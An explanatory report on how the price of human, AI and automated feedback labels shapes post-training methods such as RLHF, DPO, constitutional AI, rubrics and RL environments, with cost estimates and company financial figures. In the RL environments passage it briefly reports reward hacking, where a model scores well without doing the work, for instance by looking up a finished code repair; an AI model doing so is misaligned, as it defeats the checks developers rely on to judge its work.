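# How the Price of Feedback Labels Shapes the Alignment Methods AI Labs Use

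## What feedback labels are and which training methods use them

A feedback label is any judgement of a language model's output that developers use to train the model. It may be a preference between two answers, a score, a correction, an answer that a person wrote for the model to imitate, or the pass-or-fail result of an automatic test. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. Developers call all later training post-training, and it relies mainly on feedback labels. Post-training turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of the practical work of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, happens at this stage.

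People, other AI models and automatic tests can all supply feedback labels. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI-generated one less than a cent. This price difference could plausibly determine which training methods companies use, and therefore how much human judgement goes into a model's behaviour. Whether it does depends partly on what labels each method uses.

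### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks a model whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method for teaching a model to answer such questions well. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The recipe starts with demonstrations, in which a person reads a prompt, such as the ibuprofen question, and writes a good answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on that answer much as it trained on web text, adjusting its parameters to make the answer's words more probable. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance site, and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits people and sells their labels to labs). The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

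Writing a good answer takes longer than recognising one, so in the next step the model produces the candidates and people only judge them. Answer A is a friendly yes. Answer B is longer and says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some common tablets, strain the kidneys, so the user should ask a pharmacist. A labeler reads both and records that B is better. This record is a preference label, a relative judgement, and Lambert notes that a model can learn from a comparison in which every answer is wrong. A hurried labeler with no medical training might well prefer A because it is short and reassuring. Careful oversight means feedback in which a competent person has the time, information and help to judge whether an answer is actually good, and people can give preference labels with or without such oversight.

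Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking uses labelers' attention efficiently, although comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Training requires judgements of far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore use the preference labels to build a reward model, a second model that scores new answers. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For the prompt x and the answers A and B:

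P(B ≻ A | x) = exp(r(x, B)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers B to A, given the prompt x, where ≻ means "beats". The reward r(x, B) is a single number for how good B is as an answer to x, and r(x, A) is the reward for A. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, which keeps every term positive. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 in B's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

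The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. For each label, its penalty is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler chose B, the penalty is 0.31 if the reward model gave B a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave B a 27% chance. Over tens of thousands of labels, training finds the scores that best reproduce the labelers' choices. One number is a crude summary of a preference. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences shift with framing, drift during labeling and can become intransitive when answers are complex, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce such a cycle.

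The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a score. The model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can start producing strange text that the reward model can't score reliably. Training a reward model and then using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning step and no new human labels. RLHF limits labelling costs because people label a limited number of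 answers, and the reward model then scores as many more as the developer can afford to generate.

That saving is limited because preference labels work best on answers from the current model or a closely related one. As training changes the model, old comparisons become less useful and the lab has to collect more. *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports five rounds of preference training for Meta's Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1.

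Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, DPO, that uses the same labels without a separate reward model. They began from a known result. The model that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each answer y a probability equal to the starting model's probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

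r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The extra term is identical for A and B, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a penalty that developers can apply directly to the language model:

−log σ(β log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) − β log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns a gap into a probability. Training raises the probability of B relative to A without having the model generate new answers. DPO saves computing and engineering effort, but it does not make comparisons cheaper to collect, although developers often run it on preference data that others have published. If labs adopted DPO to save money, the price of labels was mostly not the reason.

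### What can stand in for the human

Demonstrations are the simplest labels to replace. A stronger model writes the answer about ibuprofen, and the weaker model imitates it. Training one model on the outputs or judgements of another is called distillation.

An LLM judge can replace the human who gives preference labels. It is a language model that reads the prompt and both answers and picks one. Its labels are called AI feedback, and reinforcement learning on them is called RLAIF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed the method in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model criticised its own answers using a randomly drawn principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, a judge model saw a pair of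 answers with one principle and chose the less harmful answer. The researchers converted the probabilities the judge gave to each option into a preference label, then followed the ordinary RLHF pipeline.

In that experiment, Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They replaced only the human harmlessness labels and did not economise on the number of labels, so any saving came from the price of each one. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI preference data as consistent but high in bias. Noise tends to average out as a dataset grows, but collecting more labels does not remove a judge's systematic bias towards, say, long answers.

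Some tasks don't need a judge. If a maths problem has a known answer, a short program can check the model's final number against it. This kind of training signal is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly documented post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, used the simplest version, which replaced the reward model with a checking program that gave 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The team assembled about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers, and in one experiment went through 7,473 school maths problems about 13 times. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model (2025)*, a survey, says verifiable rewards eliminate the data-collection cost of RLHF. They do eliminate the cost of pairwise comparisons, but somebody still had to write the problems and the answers. Programs of this sort can also check only some qualities of a response. They can confirm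 that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but they can't judge whether the poem is good or settle the ibuprofen question.

Rubrics extend the idea to such questions. A rubric is a written list of criteria that an LLM judge uses to score an answer. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the constitution in constitutional AI fixes criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, while a rubric in the narrower sense adapts them to one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give a weight of 1.0 to warning about the interaction, 0.7 to recommending a pharmacist and 0.3 to being brief. Answer B meets the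 first two criteria, so its reward is 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. Answer A meets only the third, so its reward is 0.3/2.0, or 0.15. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

Ideally an expert writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues instead had language models write rubrics from reference answers, producing 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. A rubric can score every later answer to its prompt, but the judge must run each time. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) recorded about 12 judge calls per task on a sample of health questions when the judge checked one criterion per call, and about four when it checked up to three.

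Finally, many tasks require a model to take actions with software, such as repairing a program or building a table in a spreadsheet. Developers train these models, called agents, in RL environments, which are simulated workspaces with tasks and automatic checks where a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe, for example, an imitation spreadsheet program with a grader that compares the model's table with a reference solution. One simulated application can support hundreds of tasks. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the work, such as looking up the finished repair in a later version of the code. Builders revise graders many times to prevent it. They also have to set the difficulty, because if the model always passes or always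 fails a task, its scores can't be used to tell which attempts were better.

Developers combine these methods, and the mix has changed. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift from the single InstructGPT pipeline to open recipes that chain supervised fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards, and then to recipes in 2026 that train several specialist models and distil them into one. Several kinds of label can therefore shape a single model's behaviour.

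### Fixed costs and costs per label

The methods differ in price partly because some have mostly fixed costs, which the developer pays once regardless of the number of labels, while others have costs that rise with every label. Human preference labeling requires instructions and trained staff, but most of the cost comes from the comparisons themselves. With verifiable rewards, the main expense is creating the task and its check, and each additional check costs almost nothing.

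| Method | Who supplies the label | How many labels | Fixed cost | Cost that rises with each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person, or a stronger model | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang and colleagues) | Instructions, screening of writers | Writing each answer |
| RLHF | A person comparing answers | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts (Ouyang and colleagues), with fresh rounds as the model changes | Guidelines, labeler training, building the reward model | Each human ranking |
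| DPO | A person or an LLM judge | Preference labels, as in RLHF | Guidelines, but no reward model | Each comparison, unless the data already exist |
| AI feedback | An LLM judge with written principles | 182,831 comparisons (Bai and colleagues) | Writing and testing the principles | Computing for each judgement |
| Verifiable rewards | An automatic check | About 30,000 checkable prompts (*Tulu 3*), one check per attempt | A known answer or test for each task | Almost nothing |
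| Rubrics | An LLM judge with a list of criteria | 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, about 20,000 prompts per field (Gunjal and colleagues) | Writing each rubric | Judge calls for every answer |
| RL environments | Automatic checks or an LLM judge | Up to hundreds of tasks per simulated application (Barber and Denain) | Building the workspace, tasks and graders | Computing for each attempt and its grading |

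A rubric is a fixed cost with respect to the answers it scores, but a developer who wants 1,000 more prompts needs 1,000 more rubrics. Simulated websites are closer to a pure fixed cost, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes them as one-time purchases. The more often a developer reuses such a purchase, the less each use costs. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by a company that sells RL tasks and so has an interest in the answer, assumes 64 attempts per task in each of five training runs, for a total of 320 attempts per task.

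Which structure is cheaper depends on the number of judgements needed. If an automatic check costs $5,000 more to set up than human labeling and saves $1 on each judgement, it pays for itself after 5,000 judgements. Reinforcement learning passes such thresholds quickly. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, so a single pass through 20,000 prompts requires 320,000 gradings. Most developers cannot have people grade that many answers directly, so they can use human judgement only in stored form, as a reward model, a rubric, a test or a set of principles.

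### What would show that price decides

According to the price explanation, labs choose a training method because its labels are cheaper than those for other methods, and they would choose differently if relative prices changed. The main competing explanations are that labs choose a method for its speed, for the quality of its labels, to keep what they are training secret, or because people can no longer judge the models' answers reliably.

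If price drives which methods labs adopt, they should shift towards AI feedback after AI judgements become cheaper relative to human ones, and shift most where the saving is largest. But timing alone can't show that price caused the shift, because AI labels became good enough for training in the same years that they were getting cheaper. Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* dates workable AI feedback to GPT-4-class models.

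Adoption should also differ between rich and poor developers. Those with little money are likely to rely on AI feedback, distillation and published preference data, while rich ones can keep buying human labels and can spread the fixed cost of an RL environment over many training runs. Lambert similarly advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and says larger operations will probably add human data later. But richer developers also tend to have more expertise. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs often prefer supervised fine-tuning because large reinforcement learning pipelines are hard to build, a reason that has little to do with label prices.

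A third comparison looks across tasks inside a single lab, where budget and expertise vary less. If price drives the choice of labels, mathematics and code should move to automatic labels first and furthest, because a program can check them for almost nothing. In medicine or law a proper check takes an expert's time, so human labels should last longer there, or labs should turn to rubrics, which let an hour of expert work grade thousands of answers. But cheap checks also tend to be the accurate ones, so we would expect much the same order if labs chose by quality. Cases where a lab pays more than it has to help separate the two explanations. A company that keeps buying human preferences when an AI judge costs a hundredth as much presumably values something about them more than the saving.

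## What a human, AI or automated label costs

Published prices for feedback labels run from a fraction of a cent to tens of thousands of dollars, partly because sellers charge in different units. Labelers charge by the hour, data vendors by the label, task or project, and companies that host language models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters. To compare these prices, we need to know how long each judgement takes and how many judgements the lab discards.

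### Preference labels from contractors

In early 2025 Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects put the cost of a human preference label at $5 to $20 and an AI-generated one at less than $0.01, a ratio of at least 500 to 1. His textbook puts the human label at a dollar or more, and *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses about $1.30 for a human label and $0.01 for an AI one. The human-label figures are compatible if they refer to different work. At $20 an hour, for example, a labeler earns 33 cents for a minute spent choosing between two short replies and $5 for 15 minutes spent on two long technical answers.

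Llama 2 offers a rough check on the $5 to $20 range. Lambert guesses in Interconnects that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million on post-training the model, using 1.4 million preference pairs. If all of that money had gone to the pairs, each would have cost $7 to $14. The total also covered staff, demonstrations and safety work, so Meta probably paid less per pair, near the bottom of the range or below it. Both estimates are Lambert's, so this only tests whether they are consistent with each other.

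Labs buy these labels in bulk. Lambert describes a smaller contract as about $500,000 over six weeks, which would buy 25,000 to 100,000 labels at his 2025 prices. The vendor delivers weekly batches, and the buyer usually rejects more of the early work, while the two sides are still working out the instructions. If a lab pays $10 each for 50,000 labels delivered evenly over six weeks, then rejects half of the first two weeks' work and a tenth of the rest, it keeps about 38,300 labels at about $13 each. Vendors often discount the first batches to win customers, so an early quote can understate the price of later ones. Lambert thinks labs have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

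### Expert hours

Expert labelers are paid much more. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

The top advertised rate is a poor guide to the usual one. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, collects listings from the platforms that hire labelers. On 4 December 2026, it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the median for mathematics and science was $90 an hour. For law, medicine and finance combined, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, two companies that hire labelers. That category can include both surgeons and bookkeepers, which accounts for some of the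 gap. But platform medians also varied within narrower fields, from $20 to $141 for law and from $30 to $110 for software and IT. Some of that variation may come from platforms hiring in different countries.

An advertised rate also doesn't show how many hours of work people get. Mercor, one of the largest data vendors, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, which an attorney on $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes. Most of these contractors must therefore work short days or earn far less than the advertised rates.

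### From an hourly wage to a usable label

The cost per usable label is all spending on labels, including review and the vendor's margin, divided by the number of labels that pass quality checks. For people who work by the hour, a simple version is

cost per usable label = (n × w × t) / (s × q)

where n is the number of people who judge each item, w is their hourly wage and t is the time each of them takes, in hours. The share of the vendor's price that reaches the workers is s, and q is the share of labels that pass.

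If three raters each spend five minutes on a routine comparison at $20 an hour, their pay comes to $5. If the lab discards 10% of the labels, the wage cost per usable label rises to $5.56. If contractors receive two-thirds of the vendor's price, the lab pays about $8.33 per usable label. The discard rate and the two-thirds share are assumptions, and vendors' real margins differ.

If one physicist at $170 an hour replaces the three raters and needs 45 minutes to work through two solutions, the label costs $127.50 in wages. Allowing for the same share of discarded labels raises the cost to $141.67. At the vendor's price it is $212.50, about 25 times the cost of the routine label. The higher hourly wage accounts for a factor of 8.5 and the longer working time for a factor of three.

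Neither figure includes the cost of review. If a second physicist spends ten minutes checking each judgement, the cost rises to about $260, so a quote without review would be nearly a fifth too low. Labs can easily overlook this cost when their own researchers do the review, because the researchers' time appears in payroll and not on the vendor's invoice.

### An LLM judge at list prices

The cost of an LLM judge depends on the number of tokens it reads and writes. Developers sometimes ask a judge the same question many times because its answer can change between calls. If it picks answer B in 24 of 32 calls, the developer learns that it favours B, but not consistently.

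Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of mid-November 2026, lists Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million tokens written. The most expensive model in general use, Claude Fable 5.2, costs 80 times as much. The same page equates 10 kilobytes of text with about 2,500 tokens. Assume that the instructions, the prompt and the two answers together come to that length, and that the judge writes 500 tokens of explanation before it votes. One vote by Haiku 5.5 then costs

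2,500 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 500 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.0005

and 32 votes cost 1.6 cents. With 10% of the labels discarded, as in the human examples, the cost per usable label is 1.8 cents.

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and developers pay for those tokens too. The last column of the table assumes 5,000 written tokens per vote instead of 500.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | Usable label, 32 short votes | Usable label, 32 votes with long reasoning |
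|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.018 | $0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.36 | $1.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.71 | $3.91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1.42 | $7.82 |

A routine human label from three raters costs $8.33, about 470 times as much as a label from the cheapest AI judge but almost the same as one from the most expensive judge, which uses long reasoning. The physicist's label, at $212.50, costs about 12,000 times as much as the cheapest judge's and about 27 times as much as the most expensive judge's. The often-quoted factor of several hundred therefore applies only with a cheap judge or very few votes. A developer who collects many votes from the best available judge on a difficult question loses much of the saving.

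Discounts lower all of these figures. Anthropic halves its prices for developers who can wait for results. It also charges much less for rereading text that a model has recently processed, which helps when a judge reads the same pair 32 times. This caching discount would cut the cost of the 32 short votes by Fable 5.2 from $1.28 to about $0.68, before discards. A lab that uses its own model as the judge pays for chips and electricity instead of the list price, so its costs are probably even lower.

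### Rubrics and recorded work

A rubric costs more than a single judgement because an expert has to work out in advance what a good answer would contain. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网) about people who train AI models, follows a writer on a Mercor project. She and several hundred others wrote sets, each with a sample prompt, an ideal answer and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each set took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The advertisement that first led her to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour.

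If "several hours" means four, the writer's time costs $180 at that rate, and the lab pays $300 under the same assumptions about discards and the vendor's share. The lab would pay about $1,130 for four hours from the physicist at $170 an hour, and about $2,670 for four hours from an attorney at $400 an hour. These prices also cover the prompt and the ideal answer, which the lab can use as a demonstration.

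A rubric's length also affects its cost. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on data vendors by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes tasks whose rubrics have 40 or 50 criteria, sometimes more than 100, and whose prices rise with the number of criteria. A long rubric is also expensive to apply if the judge checks one criterion per call. On the token assumptions used above, grading one answer against 100 criteria costs 5 cents with Haiku 5.5 and $4 with Fable 5.2. Grading 320 answers costs $16 with Haiku and $1,280 with Fable, and the Fable total is more than the physicist charged to write the rubric.

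Labs can often avoid using an expensive judge. In *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an interview on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), a researcher at Scale AI compares the judge to a teaching assistant who marks exams with a professor's grading guide. The assistant doesn't need to be especially clever, because the professor has already done the hard part in writing the guide. He adds that labs quickly bought up most of the easily obtained rubrics in expert fields. If so, the next ones will probably cost more.

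Chinese labs also buy recordings of people at work, which a model can imitate as demonstrations. People in the industry told 虎嗅网 in November 2026 that sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application. A recording of a complete piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan. Buyers may negotiate these asking prices down.

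According to 虎嗅网, vendors base a quote on what an expert would normally earn for similar work and the hours it takes, then add the cost of organising the material, writing criteria, building any environment and checking for errors. A vendor that sells the same dataset to several labs can divide those costs among them. A lab can also get more examples out of a purchase, for instance by rewriting 100,000 in different forms to make 300,000. That cuts the price per training example to a third, although the variants contain less new information than fresh examples would.

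### Environments, tasks and the computing to use them

RL environments have the highest sticker prices. According to SemiAnalysis, by early 2026 a website replica often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain heard that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack cost about $300,000. The tasks cost extra. Several interviewees put them at $200 to $2,000 each, and one founder said $20,000 was rare but possible.

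Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights multiply these prices by four or five. A seller would ask about that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same work to four or five labs.

The fixed cost of a task is its own price plus the price of the environment divided by the number of tasks it supports. Dividing that sum by the number of attempts the model makes at the task gives the fixed cost per attempt. The table shows this cost for a $20,000 website with tasks at $1,000 each, using Mechanize's numbers from the previous section, 64 attempts per task in a training run and five runs in all.

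| Tasks on the website | Fixed cost per task | Per attempt, one run | Per attempt, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21,000 | $328 | $65.63 |
| 10 | $3,000 | $46.88 | $9.38 |
| 200 | $1,100 | $17.19 | $3.44 |

Spread over 200 tasks, the website adds only $100 to the cost of each task. Even with the $300,000 copy of Slack, the fixed cost would be only $7.81 per attempt over five runs.

These sums assume that every task works. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked, according to 虎嗅网. Those tasks may not be typical of the set, and the tasks labs buy for training may be better or worse. But if a lab had to reject the same share of its $1,000 tasks, each usable one would cost about $2,460.

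The automatic check adds little cost. The RLHF Book calls a label "free" when code can verify it, and at retail prices it nearly is. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour to run code on its servers, with a five-minute minimum, so a check that takes up to five minutes costs about 0.4 cents. More elaborate workspaces cost more. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.03 to $1.92 for a 20-minute session, depending on the workspace's memory. At those rates, 320 sessions would cost between $9.60 and $614.

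The larger expense is running the model. In August 2025 Mechanize expected that within a year a single attempt at a demanding task would use about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, then the price of xAI's Grok 4, an attempt would cost $7.50, a run of 64 attempts $480 and five runs $2,400. Mechanize used the retail price because a lab could have sold the same computing to customers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. One commenter thought Redwood's estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

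This uncertainty affects how much label prices can influence a lab's decisions. If the computing for a task costs $2,400 and the task costs $1,100, halving the price of the task cuts the total bill by only 16%. If the cheaper tasks teach the model less, the lab loses more than it saves, which is Mechanize's argument for buying expensive ones. If the computing costs $10, the price of the task is nearly the whole bill, so a lab has much more reason to look for cheap tasks.

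| What the buyer gets | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human preference label | $5 to $20 | Early 2025 | Interconnects |
| One AI preference label | Under $0.01 | Early 2025 | Interconnects |
| One hour of an attorney's time, as advertised | Up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| One hour of mathematics or science work, median advertised to US residents | $90 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
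| One record of a user's behaviour | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan | November 2026 | 虎嗅网 |
| One recording of a complete piece of work | About 10,000 yuan | November 2026 | 虎嗅网 |
| One RL task | $200 to $2,000 | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| One replica of a website | About $20,000 | Early 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
| One replica of a complex product | About $300,000 | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| One million tokens read / written, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
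| One 20-minute session in a hosted workspace | $0.03 to $1.92 | September 2026 | OpenAI |

### How prices have moved since 2023

AI judgements of a given quality have become much cheaper since 2023. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate varies widely by test. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI measured declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a 40-fold annual decline for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. The steepest declines were the most recent, so they may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would compound to between 125-fold and 1,000-fold over three years.

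Those figures apply to a lab that is content with the judge it had before, and a lab that always uses the newest and strongest judge has saved much less. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by market tier and found that prices in the cheapest tier halved every 1.1 years, a 6.6-fold fall over three years. Du found no clear trend in flagship prices, because models that reason before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

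Recent price lists fit this pattern. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4, an older model, at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. But Fable 5.2, which now ranks above the Opus models, costs $8 and $40. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices on his weblog, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, and that both launched at 80% of their predecessors' prices. The cheapest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all cost $0.10 and $0.50 for short prompts. Google, however, scheduled the price of its Gemini 4 Carbon model to double on 1 December 2026.

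Willison warns that price per token has become a weak guide to what a job costs, because models differ so much in how many tokens they use. In one set of measurements he reproduces, the average cost per task for Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from $0.04 at its lowest reasoning setting to $0.25 at a much higher one, although the price per token was the same.

Wages are harder to trace because AITraining.jobs uses only 28 days of data, too few to show a trend, and comparable data from 2023 are scarce. The clearest change is in who the vendors hire. A Mercor vice-president told 虎嗅网 that early labeling meant sorting spam and marking stop signs in photographs, which any diligent person could do. Later, people chose between a model's answers, and more recently Mercor has recruited PhDs from MIT and Harvard and medallists from mathematics olympiads. The average hour of labeling has therefore almost certainly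 become more expensive, but we can't tell from this whether a given lawyer or physicist earns more for it than in 2023.

The price of AI labels for routine comparisons has collapsed, and contractors' wages would have to fall by a similar proportion to keep the ratio of human to AI prices steady. The trend in that ratio is less clear for difficult judgements, because a lab may want a flagship model that reasons at length, and such models have not clearly become cheaper to use.

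## What company accounts and disclosure rules reveal about spending on feedback

The price gap between human and AI labels gives a lab a strong reason to change its methods only if human labels take up a large part of its budget. A lab that spends half its research money on them could save a great deal by switching to an LLM judge, while one that spends 2% would save little and might keep paying people for a small gain in quality. Labs rarely publish this share, so any estimate has to combine their financial filings with the revenue of the vendors that supply them.

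### Labs' financial filings

In October 2026 Anthropic made its accounts public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $16.98 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.945 billion of that, leaving about $8.03 billion for everything else.

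Payments to data vendors presumably sit in that remainder, together with salaries, marketing and legal fees. The cost of AI labels would appear under compute, because an LLM judge runs on the same chips as the model it is judging. A lab that replaced people with a judge would therefore move spending from the remainder to compute, where the increase could be far too small to notice. If a lab stopped buying 1.2 million routine comparisons a year at $8.33 each, the price worked out in the previous section, its vendor bill would fall by $10 million. For the same number of labels, the cheapest judge would add about $22,000 to a compute bill of several billion dollars, and even the most expensive judge with long reasoning would add only $9.4 million.

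The compute bill also covers both research and serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development took most of the $8.9 billion and serving customers took less than a third. Research computing therefore cost Anthropic at least $4.5 billion in six months. That sum can include the first stage of training, failed experiments, LLM judges and millions of attempts at tasks in RL environments, but the total doesn't show how much went to each.

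Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the research computing figures from those accounts, which are $141 million for MiniMax between October 2024 and September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai between July 2024 and June 2025. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, also sorts the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research computing, other computing, staff and "other", although it can't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. These are Epoch AI's own categories, and none of them is for data. A vendor's invoice would probably count as "other" and the salary of an employee who writes rubrics as staff, so a company's spending on feedback can be spread across all four categories.

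### What data vendors earn

Vendors record the same payments as revenue, and Mercor's revenue is fairly well documented. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

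The 70% increase understates Mercor's growth because it compares six months of revenue with twelve. Average monthly revenue rose by a factor of 3.4, from about $30 million in 2025 to $102 million in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year and that Mercor expected to reach an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

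Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work, according to 茄子. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* cites a Bloomberg range of 60% to 70%. Two-thirds of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $410 million. If contractors receive that share, the $4 million a day that Mercor pays them implies revenue of about $2.2 billion a year, slightly above the June rate.

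Mercor expects the contractors' share of revenue to shrink. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractor pay makes up nearly all of the direct costs, a 56% margin would leave contractors 44 cents of each dollar. The routine label that costs $5.56 in wages would then cost the lab $12.64 instead of $8.33. Mercor could also reach that margin by cutting pay, or by selling more products that need few contractor hours per sale. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs RL environments, and a vendor can sell one environment many times.

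Mercor also forecasts that foundation model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to banks and other large companies. If that happens, its total revenue will become a worse guide to what AI labs spend. Its revenue is already an incomplete guide, because Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI sell similar work, and a vendor can grow by taking customers from rivals even if labs spend no more overall. Meta, for instance, suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and may have taken that business elsewhere.

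The only figure for Chinese labs is a rough total. Forbes put the six largest labs' spending with US data-labeling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard the number from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives would know their own companies' budgets but would probably have to guess at their competitors'. The total covers data labeling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments, and excludes purchases from Chinese vendors.

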